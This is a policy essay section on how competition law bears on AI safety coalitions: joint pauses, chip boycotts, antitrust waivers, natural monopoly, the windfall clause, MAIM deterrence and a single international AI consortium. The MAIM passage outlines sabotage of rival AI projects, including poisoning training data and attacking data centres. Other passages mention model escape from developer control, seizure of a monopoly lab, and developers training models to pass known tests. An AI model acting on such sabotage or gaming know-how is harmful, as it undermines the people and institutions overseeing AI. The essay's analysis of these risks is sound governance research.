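The leading case on group boycotts involved a private enforcement system much like the proposed AI coalitions. In the 1930s, members of a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild sent inspectors into shops, audited its members' books, held hearings and fined members that broke the rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941. The designers could not justify the system by showing that copying was wrong, because they had in effect set up a private government to punish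 it.

In another case, a maker of gas heaters complained that an industry association had unfairly refused to certify its heaters, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas to anyone who used them. The Court held in 1961 that such an arrangement, if proved, would be illegal.

Judges later became more lenient towards groups that exclude a member for ordinary business reasons. In 1985 the Court declined to rule automatically against a buying cooperative that had expelled a stationery shop. A plaintiff would first have to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete.

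### Four arrangements among AI companies

**Sharing threat information** carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal competition law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output or business plans. AI companies could probably share jailbreaks and reports of misuse on the same terms.

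A warning about an unreleased model is harder to classify, because it also tells rivals how capable the model is and perhaps when to expect it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that antitrust concerns about sharing such information may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

**Common testing standards** usually fall under the rule of reason, since they help buyers compare products. The main danger is that a company will use a standard against a rival. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable in such a case. An executive of a leading manufacturer sat on one of the society's boiler-safety committees and helped to arrange a ruling that cast doubt on a newcomer's safety device. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that an AI company that helps to set a safety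 threshold can likewise influence whether a competitor's model passes. Developers can reduce this risk by having independent testers run the tests, opening the tests to outsiders and leaving each company free to ignore the results. However, that freedom means the standard will do little to restrain a reckless company.

**A joint pause** looks like an agreement to limit output, so a court might condemn it automatically. A developer that stops on its own has made no agreement, but the risk is highest if several sign a contract to stop together. Felstead thinks the shared-auditor version, with a separate contract for each developer, would be easier to defend. But a court might look past the separate contracts. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors that had each received the same proposal, known that the others had received it, and complied.

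**A refusal to supply a non-member** carries the most legal risk of the four if companies arrange it among themselves. Nvidia may generally choose its own customers. But if the leading developers persuaded chipmakers and cloud companies to cut off a laboratory that would not pause, they would be repeating what the dress designers and gas companies did. The penalty would be effective because the laboratory cannot compete at the frontier without chips, but for the same reason the laboratory could meet the test from the stationery case, which would make the refusal harder to defend in court.

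Withholding something that members created is less risky, but AI Central reports an argument in the online journal ProMarket that Anthropic's Project Glasswing could violate section 1. The consortium's members search critical infrastructure for security flaws and have exclusive access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview. The argument would be weak if Anthropic alone decided who could use its model, and stronger if the members agreed on whom to exclude.

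Competition law's limits on agreements between companies do not apply to an export ban, because the companies are obeying the government and have made no agreement with one another. A coalition of states can therefore deny chips to a developer, which a coalition of companies probably cannot legally do.

### Why an effective agreement is easier to prove

Companies may lawfully behave alike, even if each has guessed what the others will do, so a plaintiff has to prove that they agreed. But a pause needs commitment, monitoring and punishment to work, and all of these leave evidence of an agreement.

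| Feature of a pause | What it does for the developers | What it would show in court |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Tells each what the others have promised | That an agreement exists, and its terms |
| Notice of failed tests | Tells the others when to stop | That rivals shared their plans |
| Inspections | Expose cheating | That they monitored one another's output |
| Forfeited deposit | Makes cheating less profitable | That they expected one another to obey |

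In the payoff table in the first section, a penalty worth 2 was enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. If developers agreed to that penalty among themselves, the contract would be some of the best evidence against them in a competition case. Leaving out the penalty would reduce their legal risk but return them to the prisoner's dilemma.

OpenAI's charter shows how a promise can become an agreement. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks that a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But OpenAI would need the other project's consent to assist it, and the charter leaves the two to work out the details together.

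A company can face legal action for offering to limit competition, even if no rival responds. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its main rival the terms on which it would end a price war. Valassis settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's view. An AI company that calls for a slowdown in a public debate is in a different position, but its position would be closer to that of Valassis if it offered detailed terms to named rivals.

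Disclosure laws can reduce this difficulty. If every developer has to publish its safety framework and risk summaries, rivals can learn a good deal about one another without making an agreement.

### Whether a pause could be an ancillary restraint

Supporters of joint restraint can argue that a pause is an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition that makes some larger lawful arrangement possible. For example, the seller of a bakery may promise not to open another one next door, because the buyer would otherwise pay much less. According to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, 11 states and the District of Columbia want federal guidance to make clear that a restraint qualifies only if it is subordinate to a lawful project and reasonably necessary for it, not merely because it accompanies or helps the project.

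Suppose three developers set up a joint laboratory to study a dangerous ability found in one of their models, and each promises not to release a similar model until the laboratory has tested a safeguard. The promise supports the research, since a developer might refuse to hand over its model if the others could use what they learned to beat it to market. The developers would have a reasonable case that the promise is lawful under competition law, especially if it ended with the study. If the same three instead agreed to train nothing above a certain size for a year, the agreement would not support any joint project.

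Developers could argue that even this second agreement falls under the rule of reason. Judges are reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement automatically, and no court has ruled on an AI pause. In 1999 the Supreme Court required a fuller analysis of limits on dentists' advertising, partly because patients find it hard to judge dental care. Buyers of AI have a similar problem, so a court might accept that common tests improve competition by showing buyers which models are safe.

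This argument gives less support to a pause, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who were not customers. The developers would have to argue that competition itself was too dangerous, as the engineers did. They could add that a catastrophe might destroy the market and competition with it, but a judge would then have to decide how likely that was. An unnamed specialist consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks that such balancing is beyond the agencies' expertise and arguably ruled out by the engineers' case. A narrow restriction tied to joint research might well survive, but a general limit on the pace of development probably would not.

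### The European Union and the car makers

European law addresses slowdowns more directly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for restricting technical development. The two companies and Daimler had met to discuss equipment that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust beyond what the law required, although the technology could do so. The Commission did not accuse them of fixing prices, and the agreement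 did not require anyone to break emission rules. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as standardising the tank's filler opening.

AI developers could lawfully share a test in much the same way, but they would risk a fine if they also agreed that nobody would do more for safety than the test required. In a similar case in 1969, the US Justice Department accused American car makers of using joint research since the 1950s to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. Both cases give competition authorities reason to check what a safety agreement does before accepting its stated purpose.

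A pause differs from these agreements because it would hold back dangerous abilities and leave companies free to improve safety. It would still limit technical development, so the developers would need the exception in Article 101(3). They would have to prove that the agreement

- promotes technical or economic progress, or improves production or distribution;
- gives consumers a fair share of the benefit;
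- contains no restriction it could do without;
- leaves competition in a substantial part of the market.

The last condition would be hard to meet if every leading developer stopped at the same time. A pause that covered one dangerous ability and left companies free to compete on everything else would be more likely to meet it.

European authorities have been more open than American ones to agreements with a public purpose. Mayer Brown's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) notes that under revised EU guidelines many sustainability agreements fall outside the ban on anticompetitive agreements, while the FTC under its present chairman objects to joint environmental projects that raise prices or reduce output. The guidelines were not written with AI catastrophes in mind. A waiver from the US government would still leave the companies exposed to fines in Europe.

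### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's pacing plan of September 2026 led to a public argument about these rules. He wrote that the US government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But according to Holland & Knight, he also wanted companies to coordinate on matters such as training compute, and he suggested in a footnote that government mediation or antitrust waivers could permit this too. Existing law already allows many safety conversations, but an agreement to slow down would need legal protection.

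Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded three days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because they are asking for barriers against newcomers. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules. Some lawmakers had the same concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

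The accusation fits some exemptions better than others. An exemption that only let the leading companies pause would give a newcomer time to catch up. The newcomer would lose only if it had to meet expensive standards that those companies had designed, or if the exemption let them cut off its supply of chips.

Two former Biden administration officials thought a waiver was unnecessary. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety, and said OpenAI had been doing so with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

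These replies are convincing about threat information and most joint testing, but they do not show that a joint pause would be legal, and Kanter would not want it to be. He said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", which contradicts the argument that a developer that slows down alone will lose to its rivals. Whether readers think competition law is blocking something valuable will depend on whether they accept that argument or agree with Kanter.

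Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official now in charge of antitrust, took a middle position. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern but said on 17 September that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Three weeks later, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators and wanted a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

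### Comparing the remedies

Joint standard-setting under the White House accord has the president's approval, but official encouragement does not by itself protect companies from competition law. In the 1930s, American oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held in 1940 that this gave them no immunity.

| Remedy | Protection it gives | Would it cover a joint pause? |
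|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Indicates when the federal agencies are likely to sue | Only if the guidance addresses pauses |
| Business-review letter | States whether the Justice Department intends to challenge one plan | Only the plan in the letter |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Case-by-case judgement and no triple damages | No, because it excludes limits on output |
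| Statutory exemption | Blocks whichever lawsuits Congress chooses | Yes, if Congress says so |
| Legal duty to pause | Removes the need for a private agreement | Yes |

**Agency guidance** would be the quickest to change as the technology develops. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and began a public inquiry into new ones in February 2026. They had issued no replacement by July, according to AI Central. Woodward said in September that the administration was also considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. Guidance may persuade judges but does not bind them, and it cannot stop customers or states from suing. The states that commented on the inquiry oppose special treatment for particular industries.

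A **business-review letter** would be more precise, because companies would describe their plan and the Justice Department would say whether it intended to challenge it. The department could respond quickly if it chose to. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer pandemic-related proposals within a week. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors opposed an exemption, but several favoured guidance or letters of this kind. The letter suits a joint testing programme. Companies planning a pause would take a greater risk, because they would have to reveal the whole plan and could still face private lawsuits.

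The **National Cooperative Research and Production Act** protects joint research by requiring courts to judge it under the rule of reason and by limiting damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, the companies would owe $1 billion instead of $3 billion. Felstead would amend the Act to cover limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, provided that the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. Companies could claim this protection if a dangerous ability were discovered, but not because of a general wish to slow down.

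A **statutory exemption** could go further. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law, and Felstead suggests a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. Congress let that Act lapse for six weeks in late 2025, so a pause that relied on an exemption needing renewal could lose its legal protection partway through. The Defense Production Act also offers a defence to companies that join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement, as medical suppliers did in 2020. That Act would be an odd basis for a pause, since its purpose is to secure production.

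An exemption would let companies restrain themselves but would not make anyone join. To penalise a developer that refused, the participating companies would also need permission for a boycott, which is where Ferguson's and Gomez's fears are strongest. A **legal duty** avoids this problem because it binds all companies, willing or not, and the state enforces it. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, which the Supreme Court has allowed since 1961, but they may not jointly stop work to force the government to act, as the Washington lawyers did.

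Congress has considered both routes. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill before Amodei's essay appeared. The bill had not become law by early December. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Kasanmascheff reported that the act would set minimum federal safeguards for frontier models and generally let states enforce laws at least as strict. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring cautions in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the timing and scope of any law remain uncertain with a Republican president.

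Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models and admit outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Such an order would stop one company's model without any agreement among competitors, but the other companies would not have to slow down and could use the time to overtake.

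## Monopolies as targets and as products of a coalition

A developer that overtook a halted rival might gain either of two kinds of monopoly. A company has a market monopoly if it can set terms for years without losing its customers to rivals. A company or state has a capability monopoly if it alone possesses AI powerful enough to dominate the others. ASML has a market monopoly in the most advanced lithography machines, but it could not use them to conquer other countries. A secret military laboratory might be able to dominate every other country even if it had no customers.

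Competition law mostly allows monopolies but forbids companies to abuse them. Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, an American company may keep a monopoly that it won with a better product, but it may not win or protect one by shutting out rivals. European law likewise bans the abuse of a dominant position. Regulators can wait for an abuse because they can still punish the company afterwards. They could not count on punishing the holder of a capability monopoly, so a coalition would have to act against the attempt to gain one.

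### Concentration in chips, cloud services and models

Nvidia has the biggest share of the market for AI chips, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, though AMD competes with it and Google designs rival chips with Broadcom. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this is an offence in itself, but the US Justice Department is looking for abuse. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators want to know, among other things, whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment. Doing so could extend its power into a second market.

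Amazon and Microsoft each have about 40 per cent of the UK cloud services market and Google has 10 per cent, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*. Customers very rarely switch providers. Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* attributes this to differences in how each provider's services work and to the "egress" fees providers charge customers that move their data elsewhere.

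Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count only three frontier developers, or "maybe three and a half": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. But each of the four has plausibly had the best model at some point in recent years, and other companies release models nearly as good within months.

### Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly exists when one company can supply a whole market more cheaply than two could. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, this means that

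*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

for any division of *Q* into two parts, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂. Railways are the usual example, since a second line between the same towns costs a great deal and carries few extra passengers.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has similar features. Training a model is expensive, but answering each additional question is cheap. The developer of a popular model also collects more data from users, which can improve the model and attract more users. Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before a monopoly forms, for example by regulating prices, as with utilities, or building a public competitor.

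Goldstein and Salib reply that followers can catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained a better model for just over $5 million. By one estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with compute, so a follower that accepts a slightly worse model can save most of the cost. User data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models mainly by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Customers may also want several models, if one is better at coding and another at mathematics.

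Their cost figures are weaker evidence than they appear. If costs halve every eight months, a model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $600 million six months later and $125 million after two years. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib accept this and answer that anyone can now repeat the result for about $5 million, but that doesn't help a company that wants to build the next frontier model. Their main claim, that followers stay close, has better support, since the estimates mentioned earlier still put Chinese models only six to nine months behind. Narechania and Sitaraman made their case before DeepSeek's release, and so without this evidence.

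Rivals close behind the leading developer protect customers better than they protect states. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers a developer that automates its own research and speeds it up tenfold. A rival six months behind would then trail by the equivalent of five years of progress at the old pace. The market for models could therefore stay competitive until shortly before one developer gained a capability monopoly. Goldstein and Salib sympathise with fears about catastrophe but treat them separately from market power.

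### Remedies for a market monopoly

Competition authorities have opened many inquiries into AI companies but imposed very little. In 2024 the US Justice Department and the FTC agreed that the former would investigate Nvidia and the latter Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Mint's *Federal regulators strike deal*. The Nvidia investigation was still open in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*.

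The Justice Department has also asked whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would give Nvidia control over how models reach developers. A third inquiry concerns the chip start-up Groq, which licensed its technology to Nvidia in 2025 while its chief executive and chief operating officer moved there. Ordinary mergers above a certain size are reviewed automatically, but deals like Groq's often are not. If the department finds fault, it may fine Nvidia but would probably leave the deal in place, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*.

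Britain has gone a little further. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended that the regulator consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary changes that would lower egress fees and make the two services work together better (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published that October, would give Microsoft the status for its business software. The regulator was also examining how Microsoft bundles its products and treats rivals to its AI assistant, Copilot, according to Ingham (2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*).

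A coalition could help authorities share evidence and impose the same remedy everywhere, and it could protect them from retaliation. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Ten countries acting together would have been harder to threaten. The table lists the main remedies and their effect on safety.

| Remedy | Effect on the monopolist | Effect on safety |
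|---|---|---|
| Joint investigation | Faces the same case in every member country | Small |
| Interoperability duty | Loses customers more easily | Good, because members can cut off a reckless supplier at less cost |
| Access duty | Must serve rivals on fair terms | Bad, if it must also serve reckless ones |
| Pooled purchasing | Faces one large buyer | Depends on the buyers' conditions |
| Publicly owned alternative | Gains a competitor | Bad, if it joins the race |
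| Windfall clause | Gives away part of its profits | Small |

A legal duty to supply chips or cloud services would need an exception for developers that refuse inspection. Otherwise, competition law would force suppliers to sell to developers that the coalition wanted to cut off.

Pooled purchasing works best when suppliers have spare capacity. A group of governments that together bought a tenth of a cloud company's services could demand lower prices or proof of safety testing. The same group would have less influence over Nvidia while other buyers were waiting for its chips.

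Goldstein and Salib doubt that a publicly owned developer would add much competition. It would have to outbid private companies for scarce chips and researchers, some of whom Meta reportedly offered $100 million. They would support a public laboratory that pursued a goal the market neglects. Safety research would be a good goal for a coalition's laboratory, which could do it without trying to build the most capable model.

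### The windfall clause

Sharing a monopolist's profits leaves the monopoly in place but is meant to spread its benefits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, at a rate that rises with a company's profits as a share of world output. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way in case taxes prove insufficient.

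| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives away 1 per cent of the $2.41 trillion in the second band and 20 per cent of the $2.32 trillion in the third, or $488 billion in all. A company in 2019 that saw a 1 per cent chance of such profits would have estimated the cost of the promise, continued for ever, at about $649 million. This low expected cost is the main reason to ask early, before any company knows that it will win.

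The clause would raise little from merely large companies. With world output at $110 trillion, a company with profits of $200 billion would give away only $900 million. If competition stays fierce, the clause might raise nothing. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045 that each have revenue of $10 trillion but keep only 1 per cent of it as profit. Each company's profit of $100 billion would be about 0.015 per cent of world output, far below the first threshold.

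O'Keefe and his co-authors admit that taxation might be better overall, but a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and the money could cross borders. They also worry that companies would evade the clause through accounting tricks or simply break it. A coalition could reduce both problems by auditing the accounts and making the clause a condition of access to shared compute or government contracts. It could not collect from a company that had gained a capability monopoly and no longer needed the compute or the contracts.

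### Sabotage against a capability monopoly

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "strategic monopoly" for an advantage large enough to overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to achieving one, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

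The sabotage would start with spying. Insiders or hackers could then secretly damage the training data or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on power and cooling would follow, then strikes on data centres, then threats against other targets. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

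Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already exists but has to be maintained. They want states to agree not to fortify data centres, to build them far from cities and to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack. Inspections could show that a site only runs ordinary AI services, and joint off-switches could replace some of the sabotage. They do not expect the stand-off to last for decades.

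According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a threat requires a clear red line that rivals can monitor, the ability to stop, perhaps repeatedly, a project that crosses it, and leaders willing to do so. Security also has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments see what is happening and interfere.

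Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent. Hendrycks et al. consider it useful that training runs often fail on their own, since this would hide an attack. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault has no reason to change its plans, and one that suspects sabotage may retaliate for an accidental failure.

They expect a project to be disabled if any rival considers it too dangerous. Having several rivals able to act makes it more likely that a dangerous project will be stopped, but also that a harmless one will be attacked. If four rivals each had an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping a project, at least one would succeed 94 per cent of the time. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmless project dangerous, the chance of an unjustified attack would be about 19 per cent. A coalition could lower that risk by agreeing on what counts as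 too dangerous and requiring an inspection first, though rivals might not wait for the result.

The most serious objection to MAIM is that its threat could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, especially when a leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. Under MAIM, states are meant to act on their fear of being dominated. This may still be better than letting one state win unopposed, but it is most dangerous when leaders believe they have only weeks left to stop a rival.

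### One body with the exclusive right to build

Sabotage leaves rival projects in place, whereas *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes replacing them with a single institution, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above a compute limit, and cloud companies would enforce the limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ operations. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members and to members that broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

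Inside MAGIC, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs they could prove safe. They would build something more capable only after succeeding, and stop if they failed. The site would have no internet connection, and staff who revealed secrets could go to prison. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries that cost almost nothing to pass on.

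With a single developer, there is no race and there are fewer places where something can go wrong. Five developers that each had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year would together have a chance of nearly 10 per cent. A single developer would be safer if its own chance were lower than that. But this calculation covers only accidents, not the risk of someone taking control of MAGIC. Whoever did so would have a capability monopoly, and a worldwide ban would stop anyone else from catching up.

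*Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, promises the world "democratic oversight" of powerful AI. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how members would vote, who would appoint the managers or who could dismiss them. They do acknowledge that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than several with different ideas, so they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Admitting researchers from every member country would also make secrets harder to keep, so some states would obey the ban without seeing the research and would have to trust the states that could see it.

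The United States offered a similar plan for nuclear energy, the Baruch Plan, in 1946. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections or give up its veto while its rival was still armed, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. China might see an AI consortium led by the United States in the same way. Hendrycks and his co-authors class even a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the European centre for particle physics, as a monopoly strategy. A major power left out of a consortium would have the same reason to sabotage it as to sabotage a national project.

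### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Most coalitions would leave several companies in business, but critics such as Ferguson, Gomez, and Hanley and Rao suspect that the coalitions' rules would keep new companies out. Safety rules can do this even if nobody intends it, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year equals 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million.

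Privacy law offers some evidence that rules can favour large companies. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the European Union's data-protection rules took effect in 2018, the websites they studied were more likely to drop small suppliers of tracking and similar technology than large ones. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent, but the effect had faded by the end of the year, so the study does not show that the advantage lasts.

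The American state laws avoid part of the problem by reserving most duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Fixed compute thresholds also become easier on newcomers over time. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, then two years later a company could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, and so fall below the threshold. This helps competition but reduces safety, and if a coalition lowered the threshold to keep dangerous models under control, it would catch the newcomers again.

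A company's warnings can be true even when they serve its own interests. Regulators can test a proposed rule by asking whether it burdens newcomers more than the dangers of their models justify, and whether the companies that support it would accept a version that burdens them more than their rivals.

### Easier to watch, harder to punish

Concentration makes breaches easier to catch because a coalition can assign more inspection teams to each developer. Suppose it has 12 teams, each with a 20 per cent chance of catching a breach at the developer it watches. If the number of developers falls from 12 to three, each has four teams instead of one, and the chance of catching a breach rises from 20 to 59 per cent.

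Having fewer developers also makes members more reluctant to act. If a developer runs a third of their AI services, shutting it down would hurt their own hospitals and businesses. If members would punish a developer nine times out of ten when there are 12 developers, but only three times out of ten when there are three, the chance that a breach leads to a penalty is about 18 per cent in both cases, and the reluctance cancels out the benefit of closer inspection.

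Something similar happened in accounting. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four firms to audit most large companies. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to fraud over tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456 million, by most accounts partly because they feared reducing the four to three. In AI, a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. The government withdrew the order after only eighteen days, but never said whether the loss to customers influenced its decision.

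A coalition could penalise a developer without disrupting service to its customers, by suspending new training while existing models kept running or by replacing the managers responsible. It could also require developers to make it easy for customers to switch to a competitor. Dependence on one developer would be greatest if a single body such as MAGIC did all permitted development of advanced AI. Inspectors would have only one site to watch, but members could not close it without losing all of that AI.

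### Limits on the coalition's own power

A coalition could build limits on its power into its founding agreement. Each would also create a weakness.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open admission | Founders keeping out competitors | A state joins to obtain secrets or obstruct decisions |
| Published standards | Rules written to exclude one company | Developers train models to pass the known tests |
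| Outside appeal | Penalties based on weak or invented evidence | A dangerous project continues during the appeal |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers becoming permanent | One member lets a necessary limit lapse |
| Divided control | One state or faction taking over | Members cannot agree in an emergency |

Open admission works better for a coalition that sets rules than for one that runs a laboratory. Any developer that passes the coalition's tests could receive chips on the same terms, just as countries outside the Montreal Protocol may trade with its members if they meet its limits. Members could publish what the tests measure and the score a model needs while keeping the exact questions secret. MAGIC, as a secret research site, could not admit everyone who applies, so it would have to rely more on the other safeguards.

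The United Nations learned the value of outside appeal from its list of suspected terrorists. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down a freeze on a Saudi businessman's assets because he could not see and answer the evidence against him. Soon afterwards, the UN appointed an ombudsperson to review requests to leave the list. An AI coalition could stop a suspect training run at once and hear the appeal afterwards, since a delay might allow a disaster. If the accusation proved wrong, the developer would receive compensation for its losses.

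A coalition should set expiry dates on the privileges it grants before it sets them on the limits it imposes. If an exclusive right to train large models ended after five years unless members renewed it, its holders would have to keep persuading the other members to renew it. But if a ban on dangerous training expired in the same way, any member with a veto could restart the race by refusing to renew the ban.

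A coalition could divide control of a powerful model by requiring three of five members to approve any use. Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of approving a use it should refuse. One member deciding alone would make this mistake 10 per cent of the time, but at least three of the five would make it together less than 1 per cent of the time. This improvement depends on members judging independently. If three of them were close allies that always voted together, the chance would return to 10 per cent. Members would also need real control, such as separate keys that are all needed to run the computers, because the host country could ignore a vote.

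### How long the chokepoints will last

A coalition that penalises others by withholding chips depends on monopolies it might otherwise want to break up. If ten countries could make advanced chips, no small group could deny them to anyone. But some monopolies in the supply chain are more useful for this than others. Google's and AMD's chips come from the same few factories as Nvidia's, so regulators could weaken Nvidia's position without giving outsiders a new source of chips. New rivals to TSMC or ASML would do much more to weaken the coalition's ability to withhold chips, especially if they were outside the coalition.

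Members would also be tempted to protect these suppliers from competition for longer than customers would like. They could limit this by capping the suppliers' prices or sharing factories among member countries, so that the coalition kept control of supply without enriching a single company. Neither measure would stop China from building its own supply chain, so the coalition would do best to trade access to chips for lasting inspection rights while outsiders still need the chips.
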